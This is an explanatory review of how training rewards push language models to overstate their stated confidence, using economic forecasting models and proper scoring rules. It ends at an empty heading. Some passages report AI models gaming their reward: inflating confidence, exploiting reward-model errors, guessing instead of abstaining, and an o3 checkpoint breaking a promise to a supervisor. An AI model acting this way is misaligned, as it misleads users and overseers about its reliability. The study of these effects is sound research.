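# How training rewards distort the confidence that language models report, and which rewards keep it truthful

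## What a stated confidence is and how a reward changes it

A language model can state the probability that its answer is correct. Developers want this number because it helps users decide what to check and lets software pass hard questions to a person or a stronger model. Many models go through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a grader assigns a reward to each output and an algorithm makes well-rewarded outputs more common. The reward therefore affects both the answer and the stated probability. Economists had already studied a similar problem in human forecasters who shade or exaggerate their forecasts when their pay depends on reputation or rank instead of accuracy.

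Suppose a user asks for the longest tributary of the Danube, and a model answers "the Tisza, 90% sure". The answer is right, but the model's information supports only 60% confidence, because it also makes the Sava, a shorter river that carries more water, a plausible answer. What reward would have taught the model to write 90%?

The 90% is the model's *stated confidence*, the probability it reports that its answer is correct or that an event will happen. The 60% is its *belief*, the probability that best reflects the information the model can use, whether or not it reports that probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that an answer already written is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 1 or 0. A predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about which. "Belief" here does not imply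 conviction or inner experience.

There is evidence that models hold usable information that their reports leave out. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions. They compared the probability each model gave to its chosen option with a verbal confidence rating that they elicited separately. The verbal rating was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When they decoded the network's internal activity just before the answer, they found that it held information that both measures lost. Researchers can therefore look for a gap between what a model believes and what it reports, although no instrument measures belief directly.

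### Measuring the report

Stated confidence has two properties, calibration and discrimination, each with a standard measure. *Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

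Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence. It then averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and gets three right, and gives five at 60% and gets two right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0.20, and the bins are the same size, so the ECE is 0.25.

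AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten answers make 25 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 of them and ties in 12, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60, compared with an expected 0.50 for confidences assigned at random.

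| Ten answers, five of them right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five at 90% (three right), five at 60% (two right) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| The same answers, relabeled 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.60 |
| All ten at 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Five at 80% (four right), five at 20% (one right) | 0 | 0.80 |

Relabeling improves calibration but doesn't change discrimination. If half of a model's answers are right, giving every answer 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to report confidence, therefore gives AUROC alongside ECE. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the problem in practice by comparing a verbal, a behavioral and an internal confidence signal. Their ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, yet the behavioral signal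 had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers at each confidence level departs from the overall share. The pooled ECEs cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison between them is less precise than the decimals suggest.

ECE has another weakness during training. It can fall merely because accuracy rises, as *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) notes. If a model states 90% confidence in every answer and its accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.20 even though it has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. The paper adds a measure that isolates overconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, but in this example that measure would fall by the same amount.

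### How fine-tuning changes the number

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned to produce text, and repeats three steps over many prompts.

1. The training program gives the model a prompt and samples responses. Sampling is random, so one response may read "Tisza, 90%", another "Tisza, 60%" and a third "Sava, 90%".
2. The grader assigns each response a reward.
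3. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The usual name for the difference between a reward and the average is the *advantage*.

Unless the designer arranges otherwise, the update treats a stated confidence such as "90%" as ordinary text, making it more or less likely along with everything else in the response.

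*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, distinguishes graders that are learned judges from graders that are programs. With an answer key, a program compares the output with a known solution or runs a unit test on it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the standard form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train the model on demonstrations, then fit a second model, the reward model, to people's preferences between responses, and finally train the first model to score well with the reward model without drifting far from where it began. Grading with an answer key usually ignores the stated confidence, but a person or a reward model evaluates the whole response, including that number, and may score a confident one higher.

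Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that did not depend on its stated confidence: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the needed paragraphs to make many questions uncertain. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. When prompted for its confidence, the trained model had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always reported 100% confidence would have the same figures, because its ECE would equal the share of wrong answers and its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Adding a penalty for the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome lowered the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, with accuracy at 62.1%.

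In MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, Puri described ordinary training as making models "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". The results support this on unfamiliar material, since expected calibration error (ECE) across six other datasets rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after it. On HotpotQA, the training dataset, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy improved.

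### What equilibrium means for a trained model

Economists ask whether a payment scheme has a *truthful equilibrium*, a situation in which reporting one's true belief earns the most, given how the grader and any competitors behave. For a trained model, the meaning of a truthful equilibrium depends on the grader.

With a fixed grader, an equilibrium is just the report with the highest expected reward, because there is no other player. Under the squared-gap penalty, a model with a belief of 60% that reports 60% has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it reports 90%, the expected penalty rises to 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Any report other than 60% has a higher expected penalty. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the actual belief always gives a better expected score than any other report, as it does here.

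A grader may also change. In preference training, developers often retrain the reward model on the latest outputs of the model it grades. Gauthier and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Here the language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower, and the equilibrium is the leader's best policy given how the follower will respond. Standard training assumes a fixed reward model, so the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors and produces data that can entrench them at the next retraining.

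*Performative Prediction* (2023) describes a related idea, *performative stability*, for predictors that influence what they predict. A model is stable if it is optimal on the data that its own use produces, even if a better model exists. Suppose a language model's answers at 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, and the reward model learns to treat "90%" as meaning 60%. The two models can stay in this state, because the reward model has corrected for the inflation and nothing in their interaction pushes the stated number back down. A user who takes 90% at face value is still misled.

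If the reward depends on beating other responses, the best report depends on what the others contain. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines its training target as an equilibrium, a policy whose responses people prefer, on average, to those of any rival policy. Such a policy may have to randomize. In the paper's example, three nearly equal groups of people have conflicting tastes over three responses. A model trained against a single reward score always gives the same response, while the equilibrium policy gives each about a third of the time. If responses compete on stated confidence, there may therefore be no single best number to report, and the equilibrium mix of numbers need not center on the model's belief.

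### Does a model need to want the reward?

One can object that economic models of human forecasters don't carry over to language models. A forecaster who stays close to the consensus has clients to keep and a career to protect. A language model has neither, and it need not care about its reputation or even its reward. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for putting trash in a can acquires the habit of doing so, but the process doesn't guarantee that it will come to value the reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue genetic fitness as a goal.

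The objection is right about motives, but the economic results can hold without them. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) made this argument about firms. If thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations, an economist can predict where the surviving traffic will be without assuming that any traveler planned ahead. In the same way, if "90% sure" gets more reward than "60% sure" on the same answers, training makes it more common, whether or not the model has any motive.

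Training with rewards resembles natural selection closely enough that the two can be compared in equations. For a model choosing among a fixed set of confidence values, let π be the probability of one value, u its expected reward and ū the average reward. Under the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, π changes at the rate π(u − ū). Under ordinary gradient training, the value's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, changes at that rate instead. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the two dynamics are similar but not identical, and that natural gradient ascent, a variant of gradient training, recovers the replicator equation exactly.

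*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) builds a general account on this basis, in which patterns of computation gain influence through the behavior they cause. It also explains that an analysis based on selection predicts less than a full equilibrium analysis would, because training stops well short of the optimum and cannot reinforce behavior that the model never tries.

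This limit is severe for stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before any such training, three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The factor π in the formula then weakens the correction. Suppose a model's belief is 60%, but it writes 90% in 95 samples out of 100 and 60% in the other five. Under the squared-gap penalty, the push toward 60% is about 0.004. If the two values were equally common, it would be 0.0225, about five times as strong. When Wang and colleagues trained one of the models with the reward that Damani and colleagues had used, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Damani and colleagues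 did get a clear rise in AUROC with a different starting model and other questions, so the obstacle is not universal, but a reward with a truthful optimum does not guarantee that training will reach it.

Selection also acts only on behavior during training. A model may write low numbers because it tracks its own uncertainty, or because it has learned that low numbers earn more on questions that look a certain way. Both rules earn the same reward while they give the same numbers, but they give different numbers on new questions. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes the same point about motives, which can produce near-identical behavior in training but radically different behavior in deployment. So the motive that the reply set aside matters again once training ends.

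A model's behavior can also depend on what it has learned about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents describing either a grader that rewards finishing the task or one that rewards honesty, then gave them a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time after training on the documents about finishing the task, and 9% after training on those about honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. This resembles what economists mean by playing to an audience, but the experiment tested promises, not stated confidence, and sensitivity to a grader is not the same as seeking its approval.

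### Three causes of a wrong confidence

A model that states 90% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time may be unable to do better. If it has no information that distinguishes these questions from others it gets right 90% of the time, its belief is 90%, and the report is honest. Changing the reward for the stated number will not supply the missing information. The Tisza example excludes this cause by assuming that the model's belief is 60%.

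The reward may also not depend on the stated confidence at all. Suppose an answer key gives 1 for "Tisza" and 0 for anything else. If the model's answer has a 60% chance of being correct, its expected reward is 0.6 whether the model writes 60% or 90%. The confidence it reports is then left over from earlier training or is a side effect of learning to answer.

A reward may also directly favor overstated confidence. If a grader that prefers confident answers adds a bonus of 0.2 times the stated confidence to the answer-key reward, a model with a belief of 60% earns an expected 0.78 by stating 90% and 0.72 by stating 60%. Stating 100% earns the most, so longer training pushes the stated confidence toward 100%. A squared-gap penalty counters the bonus but may not fully offset it. With that penalty and a bonus of 0.6 times the stated confidence, a model with a belief of 60% earns the most, on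 average, by stating 90%.

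## Identify the grader: what happens when reward follows apparent skill

Calculating the squared-gap penalty requires no judgment about the model that wrote the report, but many graders do make one. A person who reads an answer, checks whether it was right and then rates how knowledgeable the model seems is estimating its skill, and a reward model trained on such ratings learns to reproduce that estimate. Anyone who designs or reviews a reward for confidence should therefore first check whether it comes from a formula fixed in advance or from a judgment of how well informed the model seems.

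The distinction matters even if both graders see the outcome and are meant to reward accuracy. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models economic forecasters who want the market to think they are talented. If the market commits in advance to judging forecasts by the size of their errors, forecasters do best by reporting honestly. If the market instead infers talent afterward, from the forecast and the outcome together, honest forecasting cannot be an equilibrium. The forecasters in the model have no stake in how the forecast is used, so the distortion does not come from a wish to sell something.

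### The reputation model

A forecaster predicts a number x, such as next year's economic growth. Public information gives everyone the same starting belief, a normal distribution with mean μ and precision ν. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high ν means that the public already knows roughly what x will be. The forecaster also observes a private signal s, which equals x plus a random error with mean zero and precision τ. An honest forecast is the average of s and μ, weighted by precision:

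h(s) = (τs + νμ) / (τ + ν)

Forecasters differ in skill, and a more skilled forecaster's signal tends to fall closer to x. Neither the forecaster nor the evaluator knows the forecaster's skill at the start, and τ describes the signal averaged over the possible skill levels. The forecaster sees s and issues a forecast m. The evaluator later sees x and uses m and x to update an estimate of the forecaster's skill. The forecaster's payoff depends only on that estimate and rises with it.

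An evaluator who expects an honest forecast can use it to recover the signal, s = [(τ + ν)m − νμ]/τ, because a higher signal always produces a higher honest forecast. The evaluator then compares the outcome with the recovered signal, not with the forecast, because the signal is the forecaster's private information. The smaller the gap, the more skilled the forecaster appears.

The forecaster can anticipate this comparison. After seeing s, the forecaster has a belief about x that centers on h(s), which lies between s and the public mean. The signal most likely to look accurate is therefore h(s), not s. To make the evaluator infer a signal of h(s), the forecaster applies the honest formula twice and reports

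d(s) = h(h(s)) = w²s + (1 − w²)μ, where w = τ/(τ + ν).

If μ = 0, ν = τ = 1 and s = 2, the honest forecast is 1, and a trusting evaluator infers from it a signal of 2. But the forecaster expects x to be around 1, so a signal of 2 will probably look too high. A forecast of 0.5 leads the evaluator to infer a signal of 1, which is the forecaster's best guess of x.

| Forecast | Signal the evaluator infers | Expected squared gap between inferred signal and outcome | Expected squared gap between forecast and outcome |
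|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (shaded) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 (public mean) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Forecasters do best by reporting what they believe when a formula penalizes the forecast's own error, but an evaluator who looks for skill favors a forecast shaded away from that belief, even though it is a worse prediction.

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, trace the conflict to public information. The evaluator wants to remove it from the forecast to see what the forecaster knew privately, while the forecaster wants to use it because it helps predict x. If there is no public information, or if the private signal is perfect, the conflict and the shading disappear. Shading is proportionally largest for forecasters who know little. With ν = 1, a forecaster with τ = 9 should move 90% of the way from the public mean to the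 signal but moves 81%, while one with τ = 1/9 should move 10% but moves 1%.

### Why shading defeats itself

An evaluator who learns that forecasters shade will read a forecast of 0.5 as a signal of 2, so the forecaster gains nothing by shading. The forecaster still wants the evaluator to infer a signal of 1, which now takes a forecast of 0.25. If the evaluator corrects for that too, the forecast falls to 0.125. No strategy that lets the evaluator recover the exact signal is stable, because a forecaster with signal s always prefers to be taken for one with signal h(s), which differs from s unless s equals the public mean.

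A vaguer report can be stable. In the simplest informative equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether the signal was above or below the public mean. An evaluator who understands this uses the message to form the best available estimate of x, which is μ plus or minus √(2τ/(πν(ν + τ))). With μ = 0 and ν = τ = 1, that is about ±0.56, so the evaluator makes the same estimate of 0.56 whether the forecaster's signal was 2 or 0.1. Neither forecaster gains by switching to the low message, because x is more likely to be above the mean when the signal is, and a high message followed by a high outcome earns the better reputation. Another equilibrium always exists, in which the forecaster sends the same message whatever the signal and the evaluator ignores it.

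The two-message forecasts are less precise than honest ones. In the example, their mean squared error would be 0.68, compared with 0.5 for honest forecasts and 1 for uninformative ones. Because the two-message forecasts are unbiased, a test for correlation between forecasts and their errors would not detect this loss. Confidence reports limited to two values could lose detail in the same way and still be perfectly calibrated, so checking calibration would not reveal the problem.

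Shading can persist if the evaluator never notices it, or if the forecaster has a direct stake in the forecast as well as a reputation. Marinovic and colleagues combine reputation, which pulls forecasts toward the public mean, with a prize for being right when few competitors are, which pushes them away from it. θ is the weight on reputation relative to the weight on the prize. With ν = τ = 1, the two pressures cancel at θ = 0.25 and forecasts are honest. At θ = 0.5, a forecaster with a signal of 2 reports 0.73 instead of 1, even though the evaluator knows about the shading and can undo it. As θ approaches 1, the forecasts stop carrying any information.

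### Yes-or-no questions and a laboratory test

The problem extends beyond normal distributions. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) proved that when signals are continuous and their quality depends on skill, full honesty is impossible except in special cases. In one such case, the forecaster either learns x exactly or receives pure noise. The forecaster then gains nothing by reporting anything other than the signal, because any other forecast has no chance of being exactly right.

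Honest reporting is more likely when there are only two possible signals, because the forecaster cannot adjust the report slightly and must either report the signal or claim the opposite one. Suppose an event will or will not happen, and the signal is right 75% of the time. A forecaster whose signal contradicts the public view will report it only if it makes the opposite outcome more likely than not. This requires the public probability of the event to be between 25% and 75%. If it is 60%, a contrary signal lowers the forecaster's probability to 33%, and the forecaster does better by reporting the signal. If it is 80%, a contrary signal lowers it only to 57%, and the forecaster does better by pretending that the signal agreed with the public view.

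*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) tested this case with 94 participants at Bocconi University. Each ball had a blue or orange core inside a blue or orange shell. A participant acting as reporter saw only the shell. The ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched, or an uninformative urn, where the two colors were unrelated. The reporter sent a color to an evaluator, who then saw the core and estimated the probability that the urn was informative. The reporter's pay rose with that estimate, and the evaluator's pay depended on its accuracy. To keep the task simple, the experimenters let reporters misreport only an orange shell. In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in others 80%.

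Once they had experience with the task, reporters chose a truthful plan 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were. The theory predicts this drop, but the levels fit less well. Reporters misreported about half the time in the 60% condition, where truth-telling could have been an equilibrium, and more than a third of plans were truthful in the 80% condition, where only misreporting is an equilibrium. About 41% of reporters mostly misreported in both conditions, 30% mostly told the truth in both, and only 15% switched as the theory predicts.

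Evaluators mistakenly judged a wrong "blue" more harshly in the 80% condition than in the 60% condition. Reporters misreported more often in the 80% condition, so the error was weaker evidence of an uninformative urn there. Given how reporters actually behaved, the right estimate after a wrong "blue" was 40% in the 60% condition and 44% in the 80% condition, but the evaluators' average estimates were 35% and 30%. Their harshness made misreporting less attractive, but in the 80% condition a reporter with an orange shell could still expect an estimate 10.4 percentage points higher by claiming to have seen blue. In the 60% condition, the same lie lowered the expected estimate by 2.4 points.

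To test whether reporters in the 60% condition misreported because they doubted that evaluators would believe them, Meloso and colleagues had another 47 people report to a computer program that treated every report as honest. In the 60% condition, the share of truthful plans was 17 percentage points higher than with human evaluators. In the 80% condition, the share did not change, as the theory predicts, because a trusting evaluator rewards misreporting there. Another 48 people reported to a program that started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience. They behaved like the people who had faced human evaluators.

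In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommended evaluating experts on how accurate their advice proves to be instead of on the advice itself. That is sensible, but every evaluator in the experiment, human or computerized, already saw the outcome. In the theory, a commitment to pay experts according to the size of their error restores honesty. The experiment did not test such a payment, and its reporters sent colors rather than probabilities.

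### Forecasters who know their own skill

So far the forecaster has known no more about their own skill than the evaluator does. A forecaster who knows their own skill has a reason to exaggerate. Skilled forecasters have more precise signals and rightly give them more weight, so their honest forecasts vary more around the public mean. With ν = 1, the honest forecasts of someone with τ = 9 have a variance of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for someone with τ = 1. A forecast far from the mean therefore suggests skill, and a less skilled forecaster can look more skilled by reporting one.

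Marinovic and colleagues credit this observation to Trueman (1994). Prendergast and Stole isolated the effect in 1996 with a model of managers who know how good their information is and want to look well informed. The market in their model judges the managers' decisions without seeing the outcomes, so no outcome can expose an overly bold decision, and the exaggeration persists in equilibrium.

Knowing one's own skill does not always reverse the bias. Ottaviani and Sørensen show in *Reputational cheap talk* that the direction depends on what the evaluator takes the report to be. If the evaluator expects the raw signal, forecasters who know their skill still shade toward the public mean in the paper's main examples. If the evaluator expects an honest overall estimate, they exaggerate. A stated confidence is closer to an overall estimate, since it should reflect everything the model knows. According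 to Marinovic and colleagues, the direction also depends on how uncertain the public is about x. The incentive to exaggerate is stronger when the public mean is already precise, but the incentive to shade is stronger when the public has little idea what x will be, because a forecast far from the mean is then weak evidence of skill.

The careers of real forecasters provide some indirect evidence. Marinovic and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Lamont which found that older, more established forecasters make more extreme and less accurate forecasts. This could be because experience teaches forecasters how good they are, or because established forecasters worry less about their reputation. Prendergast and Stole predict the opposite pattern for a manager who makes repeated decisions about the same unchanging problem, with the manager starting out bold and becoming cautious.

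For a language model, knowing its own skill means having information about how reliable it is on a particular kind of question. The internal signals that Kumaran and colleagues decoded suggest that models have at least some of this information. So it would be risky to assume that a grader who rewards apparent skill will always make a model too cautious.

### Herding on an earlier answer

In 1990, Scharfstein and Stein described a separate route to herding. In their model, two managers make investment decisions one after the other, and both want to appear well informed. Well-informed managers tend to receive the same signal, while the signals of poorly informed managers are unrelated. Agreement therefore suggests that both managers are well informed, so the second copies the first whatever signal the second received. Ottaviani and Sørensen's forecaster, by contrast, shades the forecast toward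 the public mean without any earlier speaker to copy. Marinovic and colleagues add that later work obtained sequential herding without assuming correlated signals. A language model that sees a user's opinion or another model's answer before replying is in the second manager's position.

Forecasters can also herd on their own earlier forecasts. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, studies experts who forecast a yes-or-no event, receive a second signal and may then revise. Each expert knows whether their ability is high or low. An evaluator eventually sees both forecasts and the outcome, and pays a wage equal to the probability that the expert has high ability.

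In the main example, a low-ability expert's first signal is right 55% of the time and the second 62.5% of the time. For a high-ability expert, the figures are 82.5% and 95%. When the signals conflict, the second is the better guide. But low-ability experts receive conflicting signals more often, so changing a forecast can damage an expert's reputation. If between 37.5% and 40% of experts have high ability, a low-ability expert with conflicting signals sticks to the first forecast 22–25% of the time. If the expert learns that a colleague's first forecast matched their own, the figure rises to 53–55%.

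To stop this, Lukyanov adds a bonus for a correct final forecast. Without feedback from colleagues, low-ability experts always follow the second signal once the bonus reaches a threshold between 40% and 43% of the difference in pay between an expert who certainly has high ability and one who certainly does not.

The bonus must be this large because the two signals are nearly balanced. After a conflict, the low-ability expert thinks the second signal is right with probability 58% and the first with probability 42%. Suppose 40% of experts have high ability and the evaluator expects everyone to follow the second signal. Sticking to the first forecast then raises the wage by 0.49 if that forecast was right and lowers it by 0.25 if it was wrong, an expected gain of 0.42 × 0.49 − 0.58 × 0.25, or about 0.06. Revising improves the chance of earning the bonus by only about 15 percentage points, so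 the bonus has to be about 0.06/0.15 = 0.40. An accuracy payment gives the least incentive when the two forecasts are almost equally likely to be right, so a small reputational gain can outweigh it in those cases.

Even with a small accuracy bonus, up to 0.1, there is still an equilibrium in which the experts report their first signals truthfully and then never revise, because they would lose more in reputation by revising than they would gain from the bonus. These thresholds apply to a bonus for a correct yes-or-no call. Lukyanov notes that a system that scores probabilities would need its own analysis.

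### From point forecasts to stated confidence

The normal model concerns a point forecast of a number with no upper or lower limit, whereas a stated confidence must lie between 0 and 1. Treating the base rate as the public mean is therefore an analogy, and it can mislead. Under this analogy, shading moves a stated confidence toward the base rate, and exaggeration moves it toward 0 or 1.

In one example in *Reputational cheap talk*, a forecaster predicts an event with two outcomes. The forecaster's signal can take any value on a scale, so their belief can take many values too. The forecaster does not know their own skill, and the evaluator expects an honest probability. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas imply that the report with the best expected reputation has odds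 equal to the base-rate odds times the square root of the belief's odds.

| Base rate | Belief | Report with the best expected reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 55% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 60% | 80% | 75% |

When the base rate is 50%, reports move toward it, as the analogy suggests, but when it is 60%, they move toward 69%. A forecaster with no private evidence, whose belief is the base rate of 60%, reports 65%. This forecaster expects the event to happen and wants to look as if it had private evidence for it, which the evaluator will assume comes on top of the base rate. A grader can therefore push stated confidence above the forecaster's belief even if it has no preference for confident answers.

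Another difference is that the forecasters in these models cannot affect the outcome. A language model that reports the probability that its answer is correct has also chosen the answer, so it has some influence over the event it is forecasting.

### Which grading arrangements fit

The reputation model applies when a grader uses the report to judge the forecaster's skill and rewards apparent skill. A reward model can fit this description without explicitly calculating skill, as long as its scores vary with the answer, the stated confidence and the outcome roughly as an estimate of skill would.

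| Grading arrangement | Closest economic case | Likely pressure on the report |
|---|---|---|
| A program applies a strictly proper score | Payment by the size of the error | None |
| A fixed reward model sees the right answer, takes the confidence at face value and rates expertise | An evaluator who expects honesty | Toward what the grader already expects, with the complication for probabilities |
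| Developers keep retraining that reward model on new outputs | An evaluator who learns to expect shading | Toward coarser reports |
| A judge rates expertise without seeing the right answer | Prendergast and Stole's market | Toward 0 or 1 if boldness looks like knowledge |
| A judge sees the reply beside an earlier opinion | Scharfstein and Stein's second manager | Toward the earlier opinion |

A judge who does not see the right answer can also encourage caution. Meloso and colleagues point out that if their evaluators had never seen the core, a reporter would always have wanted to report the more likely color, because blue shells were more common in the informative urn. The designer has to find out whether a given judge takes boldness or agreement as the sign of knowledge.

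A project may use more than one of these graders. For example, a team might train several models with a squared-gap penalty, which is a fixed formula, and then choose the one that reviewers say seems best informed. That second step rewards apparent skill.

In principle, a designer could keep judging forecasters on apparent skill and add a payment that cancels the incentive to misreport. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe such a payment, which varies with the report. To set it, the designer would have to know how much reputation a forecaster could gain from a small misstatement, for every signal the forecaster might receive. A fixed score for accuracy doesn't require this knowledge, but someone must be able to check the answers.

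## Choose a score for the confidence when answers can be checked

For mathematics problems, trivia questions and code with unit tests, a program can check each answer. The designer then only has to choose the formula that turns the outcome and the stated confidence into a reward. Let p be the model's belief that its answer is correct, and c the confidence it states. The formula consists of two functions, a reward f(c) for a right answer and a reward g(c) for a wrong one, and the expected reward for stating c is

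E(c) = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

### Why right-or-wrong grading does not anchor confidence

The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model reports. E(c) is then p for every c, as in the Tisza example, so truthful reporting is optimal, but so is any other report. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) classes this reward as only weakly proper.

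The training updates don't favor any confidence level either. If the model states its confidence after its answer, "99%" and "70%" earn the same reward after any given answer, so the updates from the words that express confidence average out to zero. Sampling noise can still change the stated confidence, and so can changes to parameters that the model uses both to reason and to state its confidence. The reward doesn't correct any resulting drift toward certainty.

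In practice, confidence tends to rise. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong reward. It used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which scores each sampled response against the others drawn for the same prompt. Average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

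Right-or-wrong grading also discourages a model from answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that if this answer scores 0, like a wrong answer, some guess always has a higher expected score. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

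### Scores that make the belief the best report

Under a strictly proper score, every report other than the belief has a lower expected score. A score that is merely proper also allows ties. To find the best report, take the slope of the expected reward, p f′(c) + (1 − p) g′(c). Tan and colleagues show that honest reporting is uniquely best if the two slopes have the form

f′(c) = (1 − c) k(c) and g′(c) = −c k(c)

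for some positive weight k(c). The slope of the expected reward then simplifies to k(c)(p − c), which is positive while c is below p and negative once c is above it. The expected reward therefore peaks at c = p.

The squared-gap penalty from the earlier sections is called the *Brier score*, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. As a reward, it is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. The slopes are 2(1 − c) and −2c, so k(c) = 2. The *logarithmic score* is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its slopes are 1/c and −1/(1 − c), so k(c) = 1/[c(1 − c)]. Both scores are strictly proper.

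The table gives the expected rewards for a model that believes its answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct. In the last column, the reward is the negative of the absolute gap between confidence and outcome, a rule that looks similar to the others but is not proper.

| Stated confidence | Right-or-wrong | Brier | Logarithmic | Minus absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.250 | −0.693 | −0.500 |
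| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.210 | −0.611 | −0.420 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.250 | −0.765 | −0.340 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | −0.294 | −1.389 | −0.304 |

Under the absolute-error rule, raising the stated confidence by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the reward if the answer is right and subtracts 0.01 if it is wrong. If the model believes its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the gain is more likely than the loss, so its best report is 1. If it believes the chance is below 0.5, its best report is 0. The rule therefore rewards the model for reporting the more likely outcome instead of its probability.

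*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* nevertheless reduced a model's calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 to 0.128 with an absolute-error reward. Its method compares the stated confidence with both the individual outcome and the share of right answers among all the responses sampled for a question. Expected absolute error is lowest when the stated confidence equals the median of whatever it is compared with. If the model samples eight responses, each with a 70% chance of being right, the median share is six out of eight, so a reward based on the share alone makes 0.75 the best confidence to report. But the share is the same for every response to a question, so by itself it can't teach a model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones on that question.

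The two proper scores also penalize misreported confidence differently. At a belief of 0.7, reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 lowers the expected Brier score by 0.04, while the expected logarithmic score falls by 0.08 for 0.5 and 0.15 for 0.9. The worst Brier score is −1, but a wrong answer at 100% confidence has a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so designers have to cap it.

Such differences matter only because training does not always reach the optimum. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with formulas that differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Models trained with formulas more lenient toward overconfidence tended to end up more overconfident. The right-or-wrong reward, the most lenient, generally produced the most overconfidence, except for one model on one mathematics dataset, where many responses had an invalid format.

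### From abstention thresholds to a score

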